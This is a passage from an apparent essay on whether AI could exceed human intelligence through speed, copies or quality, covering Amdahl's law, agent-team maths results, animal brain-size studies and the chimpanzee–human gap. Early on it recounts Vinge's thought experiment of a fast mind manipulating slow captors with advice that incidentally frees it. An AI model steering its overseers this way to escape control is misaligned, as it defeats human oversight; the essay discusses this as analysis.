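Words per second is a crude measure of thinking speed, since people do most of their thinking without writing it down. The essay concludes that models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. It estimates that a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But this compares hardware capacity, while someone waiting for a finished program cares how long it takes. A machine that can do a task may also still be slower than a person. In 1997, chess programs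 on ordinary computers needed far more time than the best human players to match them.

Greater speed can also mean lower quality. A network with fewer layers writes faster because it does fewer multiplications in a row, but its answers tend to be worse. Copies are much easier to buy than speed because chips are good at handling many requests at once. A customer who pays double for a 2.5-fold speed-up could instead run two copies at normal speed, and with enough money could run ten thousand.

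### Vinge's fast dog

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed was the most important way for a machine to exceed people. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast "weak superhumanity" and something beyond that "strong superhumanity." To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life.

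Vinge thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could probably come up with advice that would incidentally set them free. Each of those years would be about 32 seconds for the captors.

The dog example makes a convincing case that speed can't supply an ability a mind lacks. Repeated sampling has the same limit. The example is much weaker as evidence that a better mind would surpass humans the way humans surpass dogs. A dog can't write down what it learned last year or check an argument, so its extra centuries wouldn't build on one another. People can do both. Extending the comparison upwards would require showing that there are insights people couldn't reach even with unlimited time, which a thought experiment about dogs can't do.

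Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast. A dog can't do the rewiring itself, however long it lives, but an AI that is already good at AI research might be able to improve its own design. Faster thinking would then lead indirectly to better thinking, and the size of the gain would depend on how much the design can be improved.

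### When thinking has to wait

A fast mind still has to wait for the rest of the world. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a share $f$ of a project is thinking, and thinking becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

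Take a ten-year project that is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments. It contains one year of waiting. Even infinitely fast thought leaves that year, so the project becomes at most ten times faster. The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases:

| Share that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times | 10,000 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
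| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

For the 90% project, thinking ten times faster gives more than half of the maximum possible speedup. Increasing that to 10,000 times faster less than doubles the project's overall speed.

Amdahl's law treats waiting time as fixed, which is too pessimistic for research. Someone with centuries to plan each experiment would choose better ones. If careful planning made half the experiments unnecessary, the ten-year project would take six months, a twentyfold speed-up. Simulations could replace some of the remaining experiments, but only where people already understand the system well enough to simulate it.

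Researchers can also run experiments side by side. Anthropic had its model Claude design proteins that attach to chosen targets, and an outside company, Twist Bioscience, made and tested them. *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that the company tested 1,260 proteins in less than three weeks. Testing them one after another at three weeks each would have taken over 70 years. But if each batch of designs depends on the previous batch's results, three-week tests allow only about 17 rounds a year, however fast the model works.

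Mathematics and theoretical computer science involve the least waiting for results, because a proof needs no experiment and software can check it. Much of programming involves little more, since a computer can run a test suite in minutes. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast, and says results in the life sciences are slower and more expensive to verify. Tests in medicine and farming take longer still, because patients take time to recover and crops take a season to grow. Yuval Elani, a biochemical technologist at Imperial College London, says in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that biology will eventually need robots for fiddly one-off experiments, and that such robots aren't close to being ready.

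### Dividing work among copies

One mind running a hundred times faster can do anything that a hundred copies at normal speed can do in the same time, provided it has enough memory, because it can take their tasks in turn. The hundred copies can't do everything the faster mind can. They can test a hundred drugs on a computer model in the time one copy takes to test one, but they can't write a hundred-step proof in the time of one step if every step depends on the one before.

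Copies are well suited to searching a database. They can also be well suited to proving a theorem, if there are many possible strategies and a proof checker can reject the failures. Software is easy to divide among copies once someone has decided how the parts will connect, which may help explain how over 1,000 subagents could build a prototype operating system in eight days.

Amdahl's formula applies to copies as well, with $f$ as the share of the work that can be divided and $s$ as the number of workers. But it leaves out coordination. In an invented project that takes one worker 1,000 hours, suppose 10 of those hours have to happen in sequence and the other 990 divide perfectly. One coordinator spends six minutes reading each worker's report. With $n$ workers, the hours needed are

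$$T(n) = 10 + \frac{990}{n} + 0.1\,n$$

Ten workers finish in 110 hours, a hundred in about 30, and a thousand in 111. Ten thousand take 1,010 hours, slightly longer than one worker would take alone, because the coordinator spends 1,000 hours reading.

Large organisations use layers of management so that no one person has to read every report, and AI agents can do the same. If each coordinator reads only ten reports and passes on a summary, four layers are enough for 10,000 workers. Each layer adds an hour, so the layers account for four of the roughly 14 hours the project takes. But a summary may leave out a detail that another worker needed.

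Unlike a new member of a human team, a new copy of a model needs no training to work as well as the others, and copies can read one another's notes faster than any person could. But copies tend to share blind spots. Ten thousand people with different educations might try more varied approaches than ten thousand copies that learned from the same text, and a copy reviewing another copy's work may accept the bad argument that misled the author.

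### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used copies on a scale that tests some of these ideas. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not settle whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the motion can break down. The proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

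OpenAI began with easier problems related to Navier–Stokes. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and produced a result. The company then assigned roughly 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it reached its solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Checking therefore took about a sixth of the total time, and mathematics is one of the fields where checking is quickest.

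Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. This is an upper limit, because some agents probably started later than others. An agent-year isn't equivalent to a year of a mathematician's work. By the same conversion of tokens to words, the agents wrote about 52 billion words, which would take a person typing nonstop at one word a second about 1,600 years. Much of that text was probably working that a mathematician would do mentally or skip.

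The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages, about 270 for each agent, or three an hour. On average they wrote 48,000 tokens for every message, so they spent most of their effort on their own lines of work. If each message went to a single recipient, at least 94% of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of agents never communicated directly, so a team this size evidently doesn't need every agent to talk to every other. These averages don't show how much work the agents duplicated, or whether a thousand of them would have found the proof almost as soon.

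OpenAI says it started the project partly because its internal model had just improved sharply, so the number of agents wasn't the only change. Ten thousand copies of an older model might have failed if none of them could manage the hardest step. It's hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed without giving the same problem to an equally large team of older agents, and to a small team of the new ones for much longer.

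Credit for the result is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who did this research in his spare time. They made extensive use of Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, before a breakthrough on August 15. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, the two had solved three such problems, and OpenAI's proof took the same broad approach. Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing that approach, and that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. He asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions and says he got no answer.

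OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort, but says the rumours were that two Millennium problems had been solved. It denies having seen the pair's work and says that Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. The company accepts that the pair were first on their own problem, which concerned the Euler equations with an outside force. It offered to let Buckmaster write the paper on the Navier–Stokes problem if he acknowledged that an OpenAI model had solved it. Alpöge could not be a co-author because he worked for a competitor, and Buckmaster went public.

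What the result shows about AI depends on whether the agents found the approach without help. If they did, they matched the insight of two specialists within days. If some hint reached them, they completed a difficult proof using an approach that people had already found. Even an accurate rumour that a problem has been solved helps a rival, who then knows that the effort is likely to succeed.

In either case, the result is poor evidence of thinking beyond human reach. People had arrived at the same approach and already used it on neighbouring problems. They had a lot of help from AI, so their work doesn't show what mathematicians could have done alone, but nothing about the proof suggests an idea that mathematicians could never have had. The problem had gone unsolved for 90 years, and the field had presumably spent far more than 100 person-years on it. But if Buckmaster is right that hardly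 anyone was trying this approach, most of that time went into other methods, so the long failure is weak evidence that people couldn't have found the proof. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI fit a great deal of expert-level work into four days.

### The search for new enzymes

Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a biology result that depended on dividing the work differently. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes how Anthropic's agents searched DNA data for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend against viruses, and biotechnologists use them as tools.

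The search described in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) covered 1.9 billion protein clusters and ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 agent sessions. In each task, one agent did the work and a second reviewed it. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent 19 reports to the human scientists.

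One report described an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Beside its gene was a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, arranged like those in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. An AI agent noticed the pattern while reading the raw DNA. Anthropic's scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that cells copy the repeats into separate short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and they don't know what the system does. The computer search took less than a day, but finding the system's function depends on experiments with no set timetable.

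In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that copies helped by combining software's scale with an expert's ability to notice surprises. Ordinary software can sort billions of sequences, but only by features someone chose in advance, so it misses other kinds of surprises. An expert can notice a surprise but can't read billions of sequences. The agents used about 216 million tokens in total, roughly one for every nine protein clusters, so they can't have read the whole database. They wrote programs to narrow it down and looked closely at what remained.

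The agents have a real advantage, which comes from their number. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, so a scientist could do it. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN in a story carried by Scripps News that AI is better at finding needles in haystacks than at imaginative breakthroughs. He also noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, so the agents had expert guidance.

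Others had already found the system. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but a company Mestre had advised included the enzymes in a 2023 patent application. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that many people in the field knew of the enzymes.

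Mestre had also shared drafts and unpublished analyses with Claude, and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists can't see those transcripts, and that it knew of no earlier publication. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking the work. He thinks it more likely that human knowledge and direction played a larger part in the search than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

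Anthropic did not describe the exact prompts it used. Publishing them would help show how much direction the agents had, but could not make the result evidence of superhuman insight, because Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, a year before Anthropic released Claude.

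## Brain size and ability across animals

Faster thinking and extra copies leave the quality of each mind unchanged. Bostrom explained quality by comparing humans with elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees, and animals offer a kind of natural experiment on whether more hardware makes a better mind. Mammals' brains vary in mass more than 100,000-fold, according to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014). The cleverest animals don't have the largest brains, so ability doesn't simply follow the amount of brain tissue, and researchers have looked for a better measure.

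### Four measures of a brain

Humans rank well down the list of animals by brain mass. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and a sperm whale's weighs almost 8 kg.

Large bodies tend to come with large brains, so in 1973 Harry Jerison proposed correcting for body size. The encephalization quotient divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body. With both masses in grams, Jerison's version is

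$$EQ = \frac{M_{\text{brain}}}{0.12\,M_{\text{body}}^{2/3}}$$

Humans have an encephalization quotient of 7 to 8, the highest of any species, but the ranking looks wrong further down. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel, and that capuchin monkeys outscore the great apes, which are more flexible and capable. The quotient also changes for reasons unrelated to thinking. A 65 kg person with a 1,350 g brain scores 7.0, but would score 6.1 after gaining 15 kg.

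Total neuron count seems a more promising measure than brain weight, because neurons do the brain's information processing, but it can still mislead. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one male elephant, three times the usual human figure of 86 billion. However, 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant had 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that handles most reasoning and planning, whereas most mammals have about four. The team suspects that the extra neurons help to control the trunk or to process the very low sounds elephants use to communicate.

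Cortical neurons are the remaining candidate, and here humans do come first among the animals in the table.

| | Brain mass | Encephalization quotient | All neurons | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 7 to 8 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 1.3 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | about 0.6 | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (disputed) |

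Gorillas and orangutans, which have the next largest brains among primates, have about half as many cortical neurons as humans.

This result is weaker support than it seems. Before counting the elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel's group had proposed that ability depends on the number in the cortex and cerebellum combined. The elephant turned out to have far more of these than humans, and the group concluded that only the cortex mattered. That may well be right, but if researchers pick a measure because it ranks humans first, that ranking can't also count as evidence for the measure. A fair test would check whether the measure predicts how other animals rank, and it would need reliable neuron counts.

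### How reliable the counts are

Because nobody can count billions of neurons one at a time, Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a shortcut in 2005 called the isotropic fractionator. Researchers grind brain tissue in detergent to free the cell nuclei, stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count the nuclei in a few drops. An antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, shows what share of the nuclei came from neurons. Researchers then scale the count up to the full volume of liquid to get the total number of neurons.

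The figure of 86 billion comes from four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates how precisely four brains can fix the average for everyone:

$$\bar{x} \pm t^{*}\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{n}} = 86.1 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 73 \text{ to } 99 \text{ billion}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the sample, $\delta$ is its standard deviation, $n$ is the number of brains and $t^{*}$ is a multiplier that grows as samples get smaller. Lent's group later used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. Their average count was 67 billion, and the same calculation gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. The highest count among the women was below the lowest among the men.

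Goriely finds no good explanation for the gap between the men's and women's neuron counts. The men's brains were heavier, and adjusting for weight would raise the women's average to about 79 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. Age might also matter, although researchers now think people lose few cortical neurons in normal ageing.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that natural variation between people could account for differences of 25% or more. Goriely replies that the brains within each group should then have varied that much. In 2025, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues defended the method again in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They cite side-by-side tests in which it agreed with careful counting under the microscope, and argue that differences of 20 to 50% between individuals are tiny compared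 with the differences between species.

Goriely is right that the data support only a range for the number of neurons in the human brain, from about 61 to 99 billion. But that range is narrow enough for comparing species. An elephant has more than two and a half times as many neurons as the highest human estimate.

The disagreement over whales is much larger. Earlier studies used stereology, in which researchers cut a brain into thin slices, count the neurons inside small frames and estimate the total from those counts. They reported about 13 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, 15 billion in the harbour porpoise and over 37 billion in the pilot whale, more than twice the human number. If the pilot whale figure is right, humans rank first in neither cortical neurons nor brain mass.

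Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues applied the fractionator to half of one minke whale's brain, processing the cortex in 148 blocks, and doubled the result. They got 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier figure and close to the 3.4 billion they had predicted from other mammals. They attribute the higher counts to sparse sampling. The earlier minke study used only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably fewer than one per frame on average.

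Sparse sampling doesn't seem to fully explain the fourfold difference, since the chance error on a count of 215 is only about 7%. The earlier team can't simply have sampled dense patches either, because its total requires an average of about 11,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter, and the densest block in the new study had 4,510. One of the methods probably has a systematic error, and it could be the newer one. Goriely notes that some types of neuron lack NeuN, and the fractionator would count these as other cells. Ten billion neurons misclassified this way would make up about a fifth of the other cells in the whale's grey matter, so the error might go unnoticed.

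The lower count still looks more likely. It fits a pattern across dozens of species, although that pattern comes from the same counting method. An early direct count in the fin whale also found a neuron density well below what the higher minke count implies. Counting the neurons of one whale with both methods would largely settle the question.

### Why primates get more neurons per gram

Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas compared 41 species and found that cortical mass grows with the number of cortical neurons $N$ in two different ways:

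$$M_{\text{primate}} \propto N^{1.09}, \qquad M_{\text{other mammals}} \propto N^{1.69}$$

A primate cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 12 times heavier. In rodents and the other non-primate mammals studied, it is about 49 times heavier. This is because the average neuron in these mammals also grew as the cortex gained neurons over evolution, with a larger cell body or longer branches, while primate neurons hardly grew.

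Human neurons are not especially small. A milligram of grey matter contains up to about 122,000 neurons in a mouse, about 21,000 in a human and fewer than 4,000 in an elephant. As brains get larger, neuron density falls much less in primates than in other mammals. By the primate rule, a cortex as heavy as the minke whale's would contain about 36 billion neurons, more than ten times the fractionator count. By the non-primate rule, a cortex with as many neurons as a human's would weigh roughly 20 kg.

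Herculano-Houzel's best-known conclusion is that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about the number of neurons expected for its size, but the fit is loose. One version of the primate formula, which Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use for other species, predicts about 25 billion cortical neurons for a 1.5 kg brain, while the count in people is 16 billion. Human exceptionalism would suggest a count above the prediction, not below it. People have many cortical neurons because they are primates with very large brains, and there is no sign that they have more than the primate pattern predicts.

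A heavier brain does not necessarily have more computing capacity. An elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a person's but only a third as many neurons. Neuron counts leave out how many connections each neuron has and how the brain arranges them, so they are at best a rough counterpart to the parameters of an artificial network.

### Testing self-control

In a 2014 study of how brains relate to behaviour, Evan MacLean and many colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then switches to a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the visible food and bumps into the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food under the same cup, then watches the experimenter move the food to another. It fails if it doesn't search the new cup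 first.

Across the 36 species, absolute brain volume predicted success best, and brain size relative to body size had no significant effect. This is probably the strongest behavioural evidence that larger brains improve ability. But 23 of the species were primates and only seven were birds, none of them from the genus that includes crows and ravens.

Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, filled that gap by giving the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The table sets their results beside MacLean's:

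| Species | Correct reaches | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |

Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times larger. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, but this explains only part of the result, since a chimpanzee's brain is roughly 26 times larger than a raven's. Among the ten bird species with results, those with larger brains tended to score better. Brain size therefore seems to predict performance much better within a group of related animals than between distant groups.

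The task may also be too easy. When several species score close to 100%, their scores can't show which is more capable, just as an old benchmark can't separate the best AI models. Experience also affects scores. The birds Kabadayi and colleagues tested had grown up around transparent objects. Four of the bird species in MacLean's study improved over their ten trials, possibly because they were still learning what a transparent wall was.

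It is also unclear what the two tasks measure. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, argues that they test whether an animal can hold back a movement, whereas self-control requires a choice between a lesser reward and a better one that takes more time or effort. Beran prefers a comparison by Jeffrey Stevens of how long 13 primate species would wait for a larger reward. Waiting time rose with a combination of body mass, brain size, lifespan and home range. Because these traits rise together, the result can't show whether brain size is what matters, and long-lived animals may have other reasons to be patient.

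Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed MacLean's data and found a narrower effect. Monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than chance in the A-not-B task. MacLean's team had found that scores on this task rose with brain size among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals. The major groups of animals did not differ significantly in the cylinder task. Dunbar and Shultz conclude that true self-control is unique to monkeys and apes and depends on the frontal pole, a region at the front of the brain that other animals lack.

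The reanalysis makes it hard to treat the 2014 result as a general law about brains. The reanalysis's own positive conclusion is less secure, because only four bird species took the A-not-B task and each animal had a single trial, so a group could easily miss the threshold by bad luck. Kabadayi and colleagues also mention that New Caledonian crows did significantly better at this task after training in following the movements of human hands, so some animals may fail because they lose track of the food.

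Dunbar and Shultz also found that several tasks said to test inhibition barely correlate with one another. This is consistent with *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025), which reviewed 143 papers and concluded that such tests often lack validity and reliability.

### A broader set of tests

A single task is a poor basis for ranking the intelligence of species. Esther Herrmann and colleagues built the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks, to compare young children with apes. Ten tasks concern the physical world, such as tracking a reward hidden under a cup as the experimenter swaps the cups, or choosing the larger of two amounts. The other six are social, such as using a person's pointing to find food. When other researchers gave the battery to long-tailed macaques and olive baboons, the monkeys did about as well as great apes on most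 of the tasks. Chimpanzees outperformed the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use.

*The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020) extended the comparison to three species of lemur. The smallest, the grey mouse lemur, has a brain of 1.6 cm³, less than 1/200 the size of a chimpanzee's. The lemurs did worse than apes on the physical tasks overall, mainly because of the spatial tasks and a tool-use task that only one lemur solved. On the social tasks, the seven species did not differ significantly. Among the lemurs, the species with larger brains did not consistently score higher either. On the spatial tasks, mouse lemurs averaged 51% correct and ring-tailed lemurs, whose brains are 14 times larger, averaged 44%, though this difference was not statistically significant.

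These results are evidence against a simple link between brain size and ability, but Fichtel and colleagues stress that they don't show lemurs are as clever as chimpanzees. In many of the tasks, the animal picks one of two or three cups, so it has little incentive to think when guessing earns a reward half or a third of the time. Fish and some insects have basic number skills similar to those the battery tests. Other tasks were too hard for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For example, no lemur copied a human demonstrator's way of getting food from a device, which required nimble hands. On tasks meant to test understanding of other minds, lemurs and monkeys outscored the apes, perhaps because they went to the cup nearest the experimenter's moving hand.

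Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the battery for birds that choose with their beaks. They tested eight hand-raised ravens at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. The ravens had their full range of skills by four months. They performed much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities, cause and effect, and the social tasks, but not on the spatial tasks, where the larger-brained primates had their clearest lead over lemurs.

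The test battery covers a fairly low range of ability. If a mouse lemur and a chimpanzee do equally well on a task, the task can't show what a chimpanzee does with its extra neurons. A better comparison would use steadily harder problems and measure how far each species gets and how quickly it learns. Until researchers have such tests for many species, the behavioural evidence supports the modest claim that larger brains often help among close relatives, and that a well-organised small brain can match a large one on many tasks.

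### Brain volume and test scores in people

Comparing people with each other avoids some of these problems, because they can all take the same test and understand the instructions. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. In 2019, Simon Cox and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 among middle-aged and older participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

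Brain volume accounts for about 6 to 8% of the variation in scores, a share given by the square of the correlation between the two. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly 10%, score about 4 IQ points above average on average. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher score about 58% of the time.

Even this small relation may not be entirely causal, since good childhood nutrition and health could improve both brain growth and test scores. Size is clearly not decisive, because men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, yet men and women have nearly the same average scores.

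The number of neurons may still matter despite the weak correlation, because within a species, brain volume may be a poor guide to neuron count. Of the five women's brains that Goriely discusses, the lightest weighed 1,014 g and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 g and had 63 billion. Researchers can measure a living person's brain volume with a scanner, but they can count the neurons only after death, so nobody has a large set of neuron counts matched with test scores. Human brains also differ too little in size to show what a brain twice as large could do.

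### Why brains stopped growing

The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over about three million years, then stopped growing sometime in the last few hundred thousand years. Growth may have stopped because a larger brain would have added little ability, or because its drawbacks would have been too great. The known drawbacks of a larger brain are substantial.

The most obvious drawback of a larger brain is that it needs more energy. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, or roughly 20 watts. If the brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, doubling them would increase the body's resting energy use by about 20%, and the brain would account for a third of the new total. Hunter-gatherer ancestors with such a brain would have needed to find the extra food every day, even in years when food was scarce.

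Birth also limits brain size. A baby's head has to pass through the mother's pelvis, and the human brain makes birth difficult even at less than a third of its adult volume. Most of its growth therefore happens after birth, while the child depends on others for food and protection.

A larger brain may also take longer to train. The physicist Claudius Gros argued in 2025 that training time helps to explain why human brains stopped growing. If brains followed Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that training text should grow in proportion to a model's parameters, a brain with twice as many connections would need twice as much experience. Experience arrives at a fixed rate, so a 15-year childhood would last 30 years, and many people would die before having children. The comparison is rough, because children learn language from far less text than models do and inherit part of their brain's organisation.

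Because of these drawbacks, the halt in growth is weak evidence about what larger brains could do. Evolution favours a larger brain only if it leads to more surviving offspring, and a brain that was better at mathematics might not have led to more. The halt does suggest that the practical benefits of a slightly larger brain did not outweigh its drawbacks in the conditions of the time.

Machines face different constraints from brains. Neither birth nor a skull limits their size, so developers can add more chips. Energy does limit them, but a data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain if someone pays for it. The difference is greatest in training. Larger models need much more of it, but thousands of chips can process different parts of the text at once, whereas a child can't read many books at once. The trained model can then be copied without repeating the training.

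## What the gap between chimpanzees and humans shows

Chimpanzees, along with bonobos, are the closest living relatives of humans, and a human brain is only three or four times the size of theirs. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, and wild chimpanzees survive largely where humans leave them enough forest. Many people who write about AI see this as the best evidence of what a further increase in scale could do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

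1. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains mainly in scale, and only by a modest factor.
2. This difference gave humans science, technology and control of the planet.
3. Machines can grow far beyond the scale of a human brain.
4. So machines could come to surpass humans as far as humans surpass chimpanzees.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has done a great deal to popularise the comparison, accepts the conclusion but doesn't think that scale explains the difference.

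### Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a long horizontal line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. People deal only with other people in daily life, so the distance from the village idiot to Einstein seems like the whole scale to them. Yudkowsky argues that if distance means difference in brain design, this distance is tiny, and the distance from the chimpanzee to the village idiot is far greater. The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, though Einstein may have had a few minor genetic improvements.

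The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. Hofstadter may have been judging achievements while Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs. Einstein's brain was built much like anyone else's, but his achievements were enormously greater than most people's. If both observations are correct, a very small change in design made a very large difference to the results, which helps Yudkowsky's case. The diagram is weakest in the otherwise empty stretch to the right of Einstein, which Yudkowsky fills with minds from science fiction, though he admits that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy.

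The progress of machines gives a rough idea of how widely human performance varies. The writer Magnus Vinding points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that chess computers needed about four decades, and a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion. Progress in mathematics was much faster. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on AIME, a high-school exam, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem with a computer-checked proof. Spending and methods changed a great deal in those two years, so this is a crude measure. The human range seems to be wide in some subjects and narrow in others, which a diagram with only one line can't easily show. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the single line altogether and predicts that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look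 obvious to people.

### What made the difference: design or scale

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information in the brain. He argues that organs can change size quickly when natural selection favours it, so if enlarging the brain of the early human ancestor *Australopithecus* fourfold had been enough to produce a human, it would probably have happened much sooner.

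Yudkowsky concludes from the roughly fourfold growth of the brain that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking had little value, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that did the old amount of work, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. He concedes that the growth doesn't show how much more worthwhile extra tissue became. The argument also doesn't depend on algorithms, because anything that made a large brain more useful, including having more to learn from other people, would have had the same effect.

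Yudkowsky also sees no sign that returns fell steeply on the way to humans, since *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. That seems right, although he acknowledges that selection pressure for intelligence was probably rising at the same time, which would hide some of the slowdown. Either way, this is evidence about returns below the human level.

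If Yudkowsky is right about algorithms, the comparison with chimpanzees mostly shows what a better design can do, and is weak evidence about what an AI company gains by buying more chips.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, attributes much more of the gap to scale. He multiplies a brain's computing capacity by the time it spends learning, to get a rough counterpart to a model's training compute. On this measure, humans have about ten times as much as chimpanzees, because they have larger brains and a much longer childhood in which to train them. Cannell regards the human brain as a scaled-up but otherwise ordinary primate brain. He thinks the extra compute was enough to make language possible, and that language accounts for the rest of the gap. Language lets a person learn from a compressed record of what millions of other people have experienced, whereas an animal learns from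 its own life.

This version is closer to the argument that AI developers need, but Cannell's measure does not predict the ability of actual machines well. He estimates that a human upbringing takes about $10^{25}$ operations, within a factor of ten. Training GPT-4 took about twice that by Ord's figures, but its time horizon on software tasks was four minutes. Cannell allowed that machines might need new algorithms as well as more compute, which brings his view closer to Yudkowsky's.

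### Toddlers against apes
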